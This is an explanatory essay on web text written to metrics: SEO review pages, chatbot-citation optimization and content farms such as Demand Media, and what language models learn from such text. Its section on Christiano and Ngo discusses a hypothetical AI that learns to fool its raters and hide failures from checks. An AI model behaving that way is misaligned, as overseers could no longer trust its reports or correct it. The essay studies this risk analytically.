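# Web text written to a metric, and what language models learn from it

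## Background: predicting human text and the pull of easy measurement

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers build one by training it on trillions of words, most of them from web pages that people wrote for other people. Many of those writers were aiming for a score, such as a place in the search results, a number of clicks or likes, a mark, or a citation count. A metric is any countable score like these that people use to rank, pay for or praise writing. The underlying purpose of the writing is whatever it should do for its reader or writer apart from the score, such as helping someone choose a good product. Writers who chase the metric at the expense of the purpose produce different text, and language models learn from it. Researchers have documented how metrics affect writing far more fully than how such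 writing affects models.

### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Its raw material is a web crawl, which a program collects by following links from page to page and saving what it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages. Developers then clean and filter the crawl and decide how much of each kind of text to use, which is called curation.

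In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process for a family of models whose data and code they released. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filters removed spam, adult content, documents of odd lengths, heavy repetition and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. From this pool and several smaller ones they drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1 percent of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

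What the model does with all this is simple to state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the words "So long and thanks for" as their example. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", 0.08 to "that". The training program looks up the token that really came next and charges the model a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. With natural logarithms the penalty is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Over a stretch of T predictions the loss is the average penalty:

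loss = (1/T) · Σₜ −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

The formula gives the lowest average loss when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose 30 of every 100 pages containing a certain phrase continue it in the same way, and nothing earlier on the pages distinguishes them from the other 70. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.3. Whether a statement is true matters only to the extent that it affected what people wrote. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only with men, regardless of who teaches at real universities.

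This stage produces a base model, which continues text but has had little or no practice in answering requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two steps. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction. They then show it pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, and use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the accepted kind more likely. Ettinger and colleagues followed this pattern for Olmo 3 and added a round of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can often check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. They also mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that follows the main pretraining run and still counts as base training. The two stages therefore overlap somewhat, and even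 an Olmo 3 base model has been trained on more than a sample of the web.

Base training took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. The remaining days included reinforcement learning, which, unlike pretraining, scores text that the model itself produces and makes high-scoring text more common.

### Christiano's argument

A well-known worry about AI starts from training systems by score. It comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) compares two goals. The first is to persuade a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. This can be done by trial and error, either by trying many messages and keeping those that work or by building a good predictive model of Bob and searching it for the message most likely to succeed. The second is to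 help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. The helper has no quick way to measure whether that went well, so he has to understand what he is doing and why it should turn out well.

Christiano also notes that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than adding to what they know. He describes machine learning as trial and error on an enormous scale, so it should help far more with the goals that are easy to measure. He expects institutions to give it measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit in place of value to customers, or complaints in place of public safety. For a while, people will notice when a stand-in fails and fix it. But as the system grows more complex, he predicts, the fixes will also depend on trial and error against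 some measurable target, and human intentions will gradually lose their influence over where society goes.

Goodhart's law, which applies to these stand-ins, is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measured once people aim at it. For example, reported crime tracks actual crime tolerably well until police careers depend on it. An officer can then lower the figure by preventing burglaries or by discouraging people from reporting them, and the second may be easier. The law doesn't specify how much worse a measure will get, which depends on how hard people try to improve the score and on how many ways they can do so without doing the work.

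*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) breaks the essay into steps, which makes it easier to see how much each part has to establish. The central premise is that machine learning helps more with measurable goals than with others, though it may help with both. The catastrophe requires much more than this, so a reader can accept the premise and still doubt the catastrophe. Above all, it requires a reason why people could not reverse course once they saw the proxies failing, and Clarke found little support for this in the original. He also pointed out that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's crime-statistics system, whereas tampering by an AI system may be harder to spot.

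Several readers objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that this problem is not unique to machines. Tobias Baumann noted that people, and especially organisations, already optimise for what is easy to measure, and asked why AI would make this worse. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the essay read like a description of current events. Christiano replied to Baumann that "machine learning" largely refers to a few techniques that try many things and do more of what works, but he agreed that AI does not have to be biased toward what is measurable.

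Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected more strongly, and he and Christiano debated the question at length about two years after the essay. Ngo mainly argued that an AI system able to hide a police force's failures from every survey and study would need a broad understanding of the world, and that a system with that much understanding should also be able to follow a vague instruction as people intend it. He thought developers could train the system on a wide range of instructions and expect the habit to carry over to long tasks that have no quick score.

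Christiano replied that the same training could instead instill a habit of doing whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. The two habits produce the same behaviour until the system finds a way to fool the rater, when the second earns more reward. Ngo accepted that this incentive exists but expected models to be poor at fooling anyone for most of their training, so that their motives would form around the instructions. He added that the cheap feedback used in training differs from the slow, expensive checks people can make on a deployed system, and that a system not trained on those checks would have had no practice at gaming them. Christiano expected a smaller difference, because developers also keep whichever training methods do well on the expensive checks.

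Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about organisations. Christiano remarked that measurable goals are easier to pursue, so the people and organisations that pursue them already tend to outcompete those whose goals are hard to measure. Ngo thought this was true only where success depends on somebody watching the numbers. For example, a firm that maximises revenue growth may go bankrupt sooner than one that seeks sustainable growth. Christiano replied that money, users and long-run survival are measurable too, and that firms make good use of how short-run figures lead to them. Whoever is right about firms, web pages closely fit the case where Ngo accepted the claim, because their readership depends on a ranking or feed that runs on numbers. Christiano's remark should therefore hold for web writing if it holds anywhere.

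Neither man claimed to have settled the larger question. Ngo called some of his intuitions very fuzzy, and Christiano put the chance that models generalise as intended, if developers really try, between a quarter and three quarters. Training on instructions has since become a standard stage, and models now follow loosely worded requests much as Ngo expected, but this is consistent with both habits.

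### The reply from imitation

Christiano's argument applies to systems that developers select by results, and pretraining looks like an exception. When a base model learns from a campaign leaflet, nobody counts whether Bob changed his vote. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the words the leaflet's author used, whether or not the leaflet persuaded anyone. The loss is a countable score too, but it measures likeness to human writing, and people write from many motives, including the wish to explain something or to be honest. On this hopeful view, a base model picks up that mix of motives, and pretraining doesn't push it toward any particular metric. The push starts in post-training, where developers can watch for it.

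The text may already have been through this process. Suppose the campaign wrote forty leaflets, tested each on a few hundred voters, and put only the most effective one on its website, where other campaigns copied its style. People would then have done all the trial and error that Christiano describes before the crawler arrived, and the training set would include the successful leaflet and its imitations but not the other thirty-nine. A model that predicts this text is imitating people, as in the hopeful view, but those people were writing to a metric.

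The model will probably learn to write leaflets in the winning style, because that lowers the loss. But this reply doesn't show that the model also acquires anything like the campaign's aim of moving votes, so the hopeful view could still be correct on that point.

### What makes text metric-shaped

Metric-shaped text is human-written text whose content, form or prevalence differs from what it would have been without the metric. Nobody can observe the web as it would have been without the metric, so researchers have to use substitute comparisons, such as the same writers before and after a change in the scoring, or different versions of a text that a site shows to different readers at random. A bloated introduction is weak evidence of a metric's influence by itself, because people wrote bloated introductions long before search engines existed.

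A metric can affect web text in three ways, all of which can happen on a website where home cooks post recipes. The first is selection, in which somebody uses the metric to decide which finished texts to publish, keep or spread. For example, the site's owner might count visits, put the most visited recipes on the front page and delete those that hardly anyone opens. A crawler that comes by next year will then save a different collection, even though every surviving recipe reads just as its author wrote it. This is why the definition has to mention prevalence.

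A cook who posts recipes online notices that recipes with a family story at the top get more visits, so she adds a story to hers. This is adaptation, in which writers change what they write to score better. She started posting because she wanted people to eat well, but after some years she may treat visits as the goal and think a dish is bad because few people open the recipe. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which people adopt a simplified metric as their own aim.

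The difference would show if the site stopped counting. The owner would have no figures for deciding which recipes to delete, so a cook who had merely adapted could drop the story, while one whose values had changed would probably look for another metric to write to.

Text shaped by a metric can still be good. If visit figures show that readers give up at a confusing step and the cook rewrites it, the metric has led to a better recipe. Selection can also help, as when readers' votes bring the clearest of twenty explanations to the top. Ngo made a similar point against Christiano, arguing that Google's search engine is tuned largely to things its makers can measure and still gives people far better access to information than they had before. Whether a given metric helps or harms depends on how well the changes writers make to raise it serve the underlying purpose, and judging that requires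 evidence about the particular case.

Whether a metric has distorted a body of text is a separate question from whether a model that learns to predict the text also takes on the aims behind it. Researchers can answer the first by studying writers, editors and readers, without a language model. Distorted text does not necessarily give a model those aims, because the model can learn several different things from it. A model trained on the recipe site might open its own recipes by mentioning a grandmother, which is a matter of wording. It might overestimate how many cooks learned from their grandmothers, which is a false belief of the same type as the one about professors. Or it might write whatever draws visits, which would be an aim. On the old site, the wording and the aim would look identical, because mentioning a grandmother draws visits there. An experimenter could separate them by describing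 to the model a new site that rewards short recipes and checking whether it still mentions a grandmother.

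## Product reviews written to rank in search engines

Someone shopping for headphones may search for "best headphones" and open one of the first results. If she buys a pair through a link on that page, the site's owner often earns a commission, so ranking higher brings more readers and more money. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of writing and building pages so that search engines rank them higher. Fortune (2024) put the size of the SEO industry at $76 billion for 2023.

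### How a place in the results earns money

A search engine keeps copies of the pages that its crawler has found. When someone enters a query, the engine calculates a score for each candidate page and lists the pages from the highest score down. One long-standing ingredient of the score is BM25, a formula that rewards a page for containing the words of the query. With the settings that Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, used for an experiment on ranking, the formula is

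score = Σ w · 2.2f / (f + 1.2 · (0.25 + 0.75L))

The sum runs over the words of the query. For each word, f is the number of times it appears on the page, L is the page's length divided by the average length, and w is a weight that is larger for rarer words. On a page of average length, a word that appears once adds 1.00 times its weight. Two appearances add 1.38 times the weight, ten add 1.96 times, and the total can never exceed 2.2 times. An author who knew the formula would therefore repeat the query's words only a few times.

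Commercial search engines combine scores like this with many other signals, such as links from other sites and readers' clicks, and they don't publish the full formula. None of these signals directly measures whether a review gives sound advice about what to buy, which is what the person searching wants.

Review sites earn money through affiliate links. A retailer such as Amazon gives each site a link containing the site's code, and pays the site a commission when a reader follows the link and buys something. Suppose two sites review blenders. The first buys ten blenders and tests them for a week, while the second rewrites the manufacturers' descriptions. The retailer pays both the same commission on the same sale. If they rank equally well, the second site makes more profit and can spend the difference on SEO. Testing is profitable only if the search engine or the readers can tell that it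 happened, and a reader who buys a bad blender may not find out for weeks.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, add that people who trust a search engine tend also to trust the sites it ranks highly. An affiliate site can therefore gain credibility from its rank alone. Bevendorff and colleagues name Consumer Reports and the New York Times's Wirecutter among the sites that do test what they recommend, but an affiliate site can earn a commission whether or not it tests the product.

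### A year of searches for the "best" product

Bevendorff and colleagues studied what this incentive does to search results using 7,392 queries, each made by putting the word "best" in front of a product category from one of two public lists, such as "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the study effectively covers two rankings.

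For comparison, the researchers sent the same queries to ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with BM25. ChatNoir searched 200 million popular pages from ClueWeb22, a web crawl. The researchers also analysed 79 million English pages from that crawl without using search. They counted a page as an affiliate page if at least one of its links matched the patterns of one of nine large affiliate networks. They counted a page as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks", a rough test that was correct for 79 percent of the pages they checked by hand.

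| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir (keyword baseline) | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 pages, without search | 2.35% | 7% |

Much of the gap between 2.35 percent and 42 percent probably comes from the subject of the queries. Any search for "best anvils" will find pages about buying anvils, and these are more likely to carry affiliate links than a school's home page. The gap between the baseline and the commercial engines is better evidence of optimization, because all of them received the same queries. Affiliate pages were 1.6 to 2.3 times as common in the commercial results as in the baseline's. This is still a loose estimate. The commercial engines searched a larger and more recent collection, and the baseline may have found fewer reviews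 simply because it is a weaker search engine.

The 2.35 percent covers pages of every kind, so it isn't the share of *reviews* with affiliate links either. If every affiliate page in the crawl were a review, about a third of the crawl's reviews would have such links. Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that only a small portion of the web's product reviews use affiliate marketing, but the majority of search results do. Their published counts don't establish the first claim, and the second conflicts with the 29 to 42 percent in the table.

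They then compared pages near the top of the results with pages further down. For most of this work they left out pages with more than 40 affiliate links, which were often outright spam. They averaged each feature across all pages at the same rank and correlated the averages with rank. First place has the lowest number, so a negative correlation means that a feature was higher near the top. Pages near the top had more affiliate links (−0.99), were longer (−0.98), used a less varied vocabulary (0.59 for the ratio of different words to all words) and were easier to read (0.94 for a measure of reading difficulty).

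These correlations are so high partly because averaging removes most of the differences between individual pages. A small but steady trend across 20 averages can give a correlation close to 1. For individual pages, length and the number of affiliate links were poor predictors of rank.

It is also unclear how much worse the higher-ranked pages were for readers. Long reviews can be thorough, and readers usually welcome simple text. Longer texts repeat more words whoever writes them, which makes the vocabulary measure less reliable. The researchers' own reading of the pages is better evidence. They found that as affiliate links increased, reviews tended to become lists with a little filler text for each product. They did not check whether the recommended products were any good.

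The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 such sites in the Google results, they judged one to be an authentic review site, seven to be review farms that produce shallow product lists in bulk, and four to be spam. Another 14 were shops and 14 were magazines. The two researchers who did the sorting sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and in those cases they counted it as a magazine.

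Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the year. After two of them, in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the results, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell sharply. Updates in February and April 2023 brought smaller drops. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. The same figure for Bing started much higher and fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023, though Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted deliberately.

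The researchers conclude that search companies and SEO writers take turns adjusting to each other, and that Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the study. The vocabulary of the results kept getting more repetitive on all three engines. One year of data can't show whether Google is worse than it was a decade ago, and the researchers chose product reviews because they expected the genre to be especially vulnerable.

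A crawler that collects pages without regard to rank will gather a much smaller proportion of affiliate reviews than a shopper sees in search results, so Google's first page is a poor guide to what a crawl used to train a language model contains. But affiliate links are only one sign of optimization. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate by Lewandowski and colleagues that at least 80 percent of web pages use some form of SEO, although the checks behind it include technical matters such as loading speed. A crawl also contains pages that people wrote to rank but that never did, which hardly any shoppers will see.

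### Authors who copy the winner

The Bevendorff study can't distinguish selection, where search engines favour a kind of review that would have existed anyway, from adaptation, where authors rewrite their reviews to look like the ones at the top. Raifer and colleagues studied adaptation directly by running a competition in which they controlled the ranking and kept every draft.

Fifty-two students on a university course about search wrote the documents, which were plain text of at most 150 words. The researchers chose 31 queries, most of them commercial, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student wrote for three queries and normally had four rivals on each. Everyone began with the same example of a relevant document. Over eight rounds, the students could edit their texts after seeing the previous round's documents and ranking. High rankings earned them extra credit toward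 the exam.

The students didn't know the ranking formula, which combined 25 features of the text, including BM25. They could borrow passages from one another, but a complete copy was ranked last. Hired readers checked for unnatural repetition of words, and the organisers sometimes moved offending documents down a place.

The students competed seriously. Only two never won a round, and nobody won more than 11 of a possible 24. To see how losers became winners, Raifer and colleagues looked at documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before reaching first place. These documents moved toward recent winners on every feature examined. Students whose documents started with too few of the query's words added more, and documents that started above the winners on a feature came down. The students couldn't see the features, so they must have changed them by making their texts resemble the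 winning text.

The researchers also tried to predict which of the previous losers would win next, based only on how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. Their best program correctly labelled 87.8 percent of documents as winners or losers. Labelling every document a loser would have been correct for 75.3 percent of them.

Copying the winner is a sensible strategy for an author who can see rankings but not the formula, and Raifer and colleagues support this with a mathematical model. Suppose each document has a position between 0 and 1, and the score rises to a single peak somewhere on that line and falls on both sides. An author at 0.2 loses to an author at 0.6, who then has no reason to move. The peak can't be at or below 0.2, since the document at 0.2 would then have won. Moving further from the winner is pointless, but moving toward it may help. Jumping past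 0.6 might also help, but the model penalizes larger changes.

They prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium in which every author minimises her worst possible regret, the gap between what she earned and what she could have earned had she known the formula. The ranking formula they actually used had a more complicated shape than the one in their model, but the students behaved much as the model predicts.

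Five readers judged whether each document answered the query, and the share they found relevant generally fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues attribute this decline to SEO, but the rules of the contest also contributed. From the second round, the ranking rewarded documents for differing from the relevant example that everyone had started with, and the students had been told that their texts didn't have to be relevant. Some responded by adding noise and unrelated material. Word repetition is clearer evidence of the incentive's effect. It became more common again after the fifth round, when the organisers increased the reward for high places, although they suspected that the new reward scheme had caused some confusion in that round.

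Real web pages show a similar pattern. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) followed successive versions of pages in an older crawl, ClueWeb09, and found that pages that rose to first place for a query had become more like earlier top pages. The paper had no direct evidence that the people who wrote those pages were trying to rank for the queries. In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), students who tried to rank for several queries at once also borrowed from earlier winners, but found the task much harder when a neural network did the ranking. A survey, *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), reports the same copying in contests between people and writing programs, and between programs alone. As documents become more like the winner, the collection becomes less varied.

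When authors rewrite their pages in response to a search engine's ranking, listing pages in order of probable relevance is not always best for users. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat et al., 2017) proves this and shows that users sometimes do better overall if the engine adds some randomness to the order. The usual theory of search, which recommends ordering by probable relevance, assumes that the pages are fixed.

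### Google's rules and the European Commission

Search companies more often respond with new ranking methods and penalties. In 2011, Google's Panda update changed its ranking to demote mass-produced articles, and in March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "site reputation abuse", also known as parasite SEO. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish the lender's pages and links. The lender benefits from the website's good ranking, and readers believe they are dealing with a source they know. Google enforced the rule through manual actions, which are penalties against particular sites. It began doing so in Europe in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026).

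News publishers complained that they were losing visibility and income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) gave the maximum fine as 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual turnover. Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission objected to Google demoting publishers for carrying material from commercial partners, which the Commission regarded as a common and legitimate way to earn money. Google replied that the inquiry was misguided and would expose Europeans to more spam, and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

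Google then partly gave way. Since 30 August 2026, its manual actions under this rule have not affected results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The rule still applies elsewhere, according to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*. A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the repeal of the policy. But *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026) explains that Google has replaced the European penalties with a system that can rank a section of a website separately from the rest. A partner's pages can therefore still lose the benefit of the host's reputation.

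Both sides in this dispute have money at stake, and neither has published a test of whether the demoted pages gave readers bad advice. The rule also covers only pages that outsiders place on a well-known site, so it doesn't apply to a magazine whose own staff produce thin product lists. In the Bevendorff study, magazines were the most common newcomers among the leading sites, which the researchers took as a hint that adding a low-quality review section is profitable for a magazine.

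### Pages written for chatbots to cite

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini their shopping questions. The chatbot searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer that may cite a few of them. Publishers worry that they will lose visitors as a result. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 percent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 percent of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that chatbots will cite or mention them. The firms that sell it recommend adding features such as lists of frequently asked questions and summary boxes.

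In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues tested rewriting web pages to make them more prominent in chatbots' answers. They used about 1,000 queries and reported gains, measured mainly by how many words of an answer dealt with the rewritten page. A broader test the next year, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), had discouraging results. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents covering shop products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. A language model rewrote documents in nine ways, for example by adding statistics or adopting a more authoritative tone. In a separate call, a model then answered each query from a set of documents, and the researchers recorded whether it cited the rewritten document earlier than the original.

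With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a statistically significant gain. The best method was adding a summary to the top of a shop's product description, which moved the product up 0.36 places on average. Placing the original description first among the documents the model read moved the product up 2.77 places. None of the nine methods worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

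When a method did help, the gain shrank as more competing documents adopted it, because one document can move up only if another moves down. Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. However, they placed documents first by hand, so they measured the benefit of a high position, not how an author could get one.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, with 468,037 citations in all. The questions were about home internet providers and specialised business software. In the larger home-internet collection, pages with a list of frequently asked questions, which GEO firms recommend, received 18.1 percent more citations than pages without one. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, those with a list received 3.4 percent fewer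 citations, a statistically insignificant difference. The lists were more common on websites that chatbots cited often for other reasons. Summary boxes, author details, special markup for search engines and faster loading also showed no significant benefit within a website.

Pages that closely matched the question were cited more often. A title that matched one standard deviation better was associated with 14.1 percent more citations, and a paragraph that matched one standard deviation better with 15.5 percent more. But all the page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while the chatbot's own searches explained 32 percent. When Chen and Koudas repeated the questions, ChatGPT cited 43.8 percent of the pages at the top of its internal search results and 3.5 percent of those in places 11 to 20.

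Both studies suggest that a page's position in search results matters most, but they differ on which search. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97 percent were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, so success on Google doesn't transfer to ChatGPT in the way that Puerto and colleagues suggested. ChatGPT also writes new search queries each time it answers a question. An author who wants to copy the top-ranked pages can still identify them, because OpenAI's developer interface lists the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, in order. But the cited pages change quickly. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same questions twice in one day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15 percent.

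ChatGPT can mention a well-known brand without citing any page that names it. In the home-internet answers, this happened in 46 percent of its mentions of brands that the user hadn't named. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT identical product descriptions under different brand names and told it that the names were random. The same description reached the model's top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another. The model already favored some brands over others, though the experiment doesn't show which texts that preference came from.

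Chen and Koudas used small versions of the models through APIs, with questions from organisations that wanted to track their own visibility, so ordinary users of the full products may see different results. Their comparison of websites also can't prove that better matching causes more citations. If it does, a publisher could respond with one page that clearly answers a common question, or with hundreds of thin pages that each repeat a slightly different question in the title.

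## Content farms: articles commissioned by predicted advertising revenue

A content farm is a company that commissions huge numbers of cheap articles, each answering a question people type into search engines, and sells advertising beside them. This was already a large business by 2010. The best-known content farm was Demand Media, a Californian company that owned the how-to site eHow and also sold internet domain names. Unlike an affiliate review, an eHow article could earn money when a reader clicked an advertisement, even if she bought nothing. Demand Media estimated this income in advance and commissioned an article only if the estimate was high enough.

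### From search terms to a title

In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, a radio interview from 2009, the journalist Daniel Roth, who had written about the company for Wired, described how one article was produced. A program found that people were searching for "cake" and "butterfly", that advertisers paid well for those words, and that few web pages covered them together. A second program looked for longer searches containing both words. A freelance proofreader turned the result into the headline "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies" for eight cents. Another proofreader changed it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating" for the same fee. A freelance writer then picked the title from a list and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50.

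Yehaskel and Kjallbring (2014), in *System and method for evaluating search queries to identify titles*, a patent that they and Demand Media had applied for in 2010, explain how a program can make the estimate. For a search term with enough data, they calculate

lifetime value = monthly views × advertising rate × click rate × 12 × years

The advertising rate is what advertisers pay for the term, the click rate is the share of people who click on the advertisements, and the last number is how many years people will want the article. If a page gets 50 views a month for five years, 4 percent of viewers click, and each click brings in 50 cents, the lifetime value is $60, well above the fees in Roth's example. If each click brought in only five cents, the value would be $6 and the article would lose money, even though the question it answers might be just as common and just as important to the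 people asking it.

A program can fill in every number in this formula before the article exists. The click rate comes from advertisements shown with search results for the term, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the article. Yehaskel and Kjallbring acknowledge that many other things affect what an article earns, but they assume that articles connected to a term will, on average, earn the term's estimated value.

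A new query takes its value from the known term that it most resembles. The program compares the words of the two and calculates

matching score = (m/k)² × (m/q)

where k is the number of words in the known term, q is the number in the query and m is the number they share. Minor words such as "to" count as a tenth of a word. The patent's example is the query "Easiest Hearing Aid to Use", for which q is 3.2. The known term "hearing aid" scores 0.625 and "hearing" scores 0.3125. "To use financial aid" shares three words with the query but scores only 0.11, below the suggested cut-off of 0.2. The query therefore takes the value of "hearing aid", and if that value is high enough, it becomes a title. Someone who types this query wants to know which hearing aid is easiest to use, but the program values the article like any other article about hearing aids.

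The patent may not match the system Demand Media ran, but the company's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to US regulators, confirms the outline. The report describes analysing search queries to find commercially valuable topics and creating content "with a predicted economic return above a minimum threshold".

*Systems, Methods and Machine Readable Mediums to Select a Title* (Reese, 2012), a Demand Media patent application, also proposes starting from titles that already exist. A program collects the titles of web pages, removes brand names and minor words, and counts how often each title occurs. It adds the number of links to pages with that title to that count and keeps the titles with high totals. It can also require a minimum advertising price. One example is "How to tie a necktie for beginners". This method would favour subjects that many pages already covered, whereas Roth's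 butterfly article filled a gap.

The contests and search results in the previous section ranked text that already existed. Demand Media used its metric to choose among articles that nobody had written yet, so the metric influenced which subjects the web covered. According to Roth, the company had once let editors choose the subjects, and found that the algorithm's titles were worth five times as much. He also said that advertisers wouldn't pay to appear next to political or breaking news, because they wanted to be near subjects that lead people to buy things.

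### What an article cost and earned

Demand Media produced an average of more than 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010, using over 10,000 freelancers, according to its share prospectus, as quoted in The Domains' *Demand Media files for its IPO today* (2010). eHow had about 2 million articles and videos that summer, according to MediaShift's *Your guide to next generation content farms* (2010). By early 2012, Demand Media counted more than 3 million text articles on eHow.

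Demand Media's total revenue, including domain names, was $198 million in 2009 and $179 million in the first nine months of 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011). eHow brought in about a quarter of the 2010 total and 31 percent of the 2011 total. In 2011, 54 percent of eHow's page views came from Google searches, and advertising and content deals with Google brought in 33 percent of the company's revenue.

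Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) cited a figure from the prospectus of $11.81 in revenue per thousand page views. The fees in Roth's example come to about $17.70, so an article earning at that rate would recover them after about 1,500 views, or about four a day for a year. This leaves out the company's other costs, such as office staff and computers. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that the company based its production spending on what advertisers would pay.

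The company judged its spending by the internal rate of return, which is the yearly discount rate at which an investment's later income is worth exactly what the investment cost. For example, a $20 article that brings in $12 at the end of each of two years has a rate of return of 13 percent, while one that brings in the whole $24 at the end of the first year has a rate of 20 percent. The prospectus reported a return of 58 percent on articles that eHow published in the third quarter of 2008, according to Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), a blog post by someone who had worked at a rival, Answers.com. The company was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to choose a good quarter.

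Even so, Demand Media was losing money. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) put its 2009 loss at $22 million, and the Los Angeles Times put it at $30 million. The articles could still have been profitable, because the rate of return included production costs and certain direct costs but not the company's other expenses. Fortune also noted that the company spread the cost of its content over five years, which made its current losses look smaller.

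### What the writer, the company and the reader wanted

The writer wanted the fee for the butterfly article, the company wanted advertising revenue from it, and the reader wanted to make butterflies for a cake.

Because the fee was fixed, writers earned more per hour by working faster. A $15 article paid $30 an hour if it took half an hour to write, and $5 an hour if it took three hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), a freelancer compared the job to working at McDonald's, "but for writers", though she also found it oddly addictive. In Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011), another said that when assignments became scarce that year, she claimed titles as fast as she could without looking at them. The titles on offer included how to build a continuous electrical generator. If the people searching for that wanted a machine that runs without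 fuel, no honest instructions exist, but the formula for lifetime value would not have excluded the title, since people can search often for things that are impossible.

The company had editors check facts and references, and it used a program to look for plagiarism. It had some reason to care about quality, because it would have lost revenue if readers had learned to avoid eHow or a search engine had demoted it. But a disappointed reader had already seen the advertisements, and might have clicked one in the hope of a better answer. The company also calculated its returns on each quarter's content as a whole, which would not show whether a particular article had helped anyone.

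Readers often got something useful. Roth thought some of the articles and videos were worthless, some were pretty good and none were great. His example of a good one gave a decent seven-step method for getting rid of wasps in a swimming pool. A reader with that problem mainly needs a sensible list of things to try, and a careful writer can put one together from other sources in an hour. But the reader has no assurance that the writer has tried the steps and knows they work, since $15 pays for very little testing.

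A writer's lack of first-hand knowledge matters more for some titles than for others. *My Summer on the Content Farm*, Collins's account of working as a Demand Media copy editor, lists "Kosher Restaurants in Cluj-Napoca, Romania" among the titles. A traveller needs to know which restaurants are open and whether they are really kosher. A freelancer in another country could copy a few names from other websites, and the traveller would have trouble telling that article from one by someone who had eaten there.

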